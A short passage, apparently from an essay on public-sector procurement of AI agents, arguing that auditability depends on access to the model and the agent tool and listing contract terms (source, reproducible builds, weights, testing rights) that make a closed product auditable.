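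A system is only as easy to audit as the parts that could do the damage. OpenClaw's public code would do little to help reviewers check filing decisions made by a remote closed model. If the agent tool were closed and the model open, reviewers could test the model thoroughly and still not know whether the tool enforced its limits.

An agency can therefore use its contract to make a closed product much easier to audit. It can ask for the source code, the right to rebuild the program and compare the result with the delivered version, a copy of the weights, and permission to test and publish. If the supplier agreed to all this, the agency could examine the closed product about as well as an open one, but it would still miss the flaws that outsiders such as Freund might have found.
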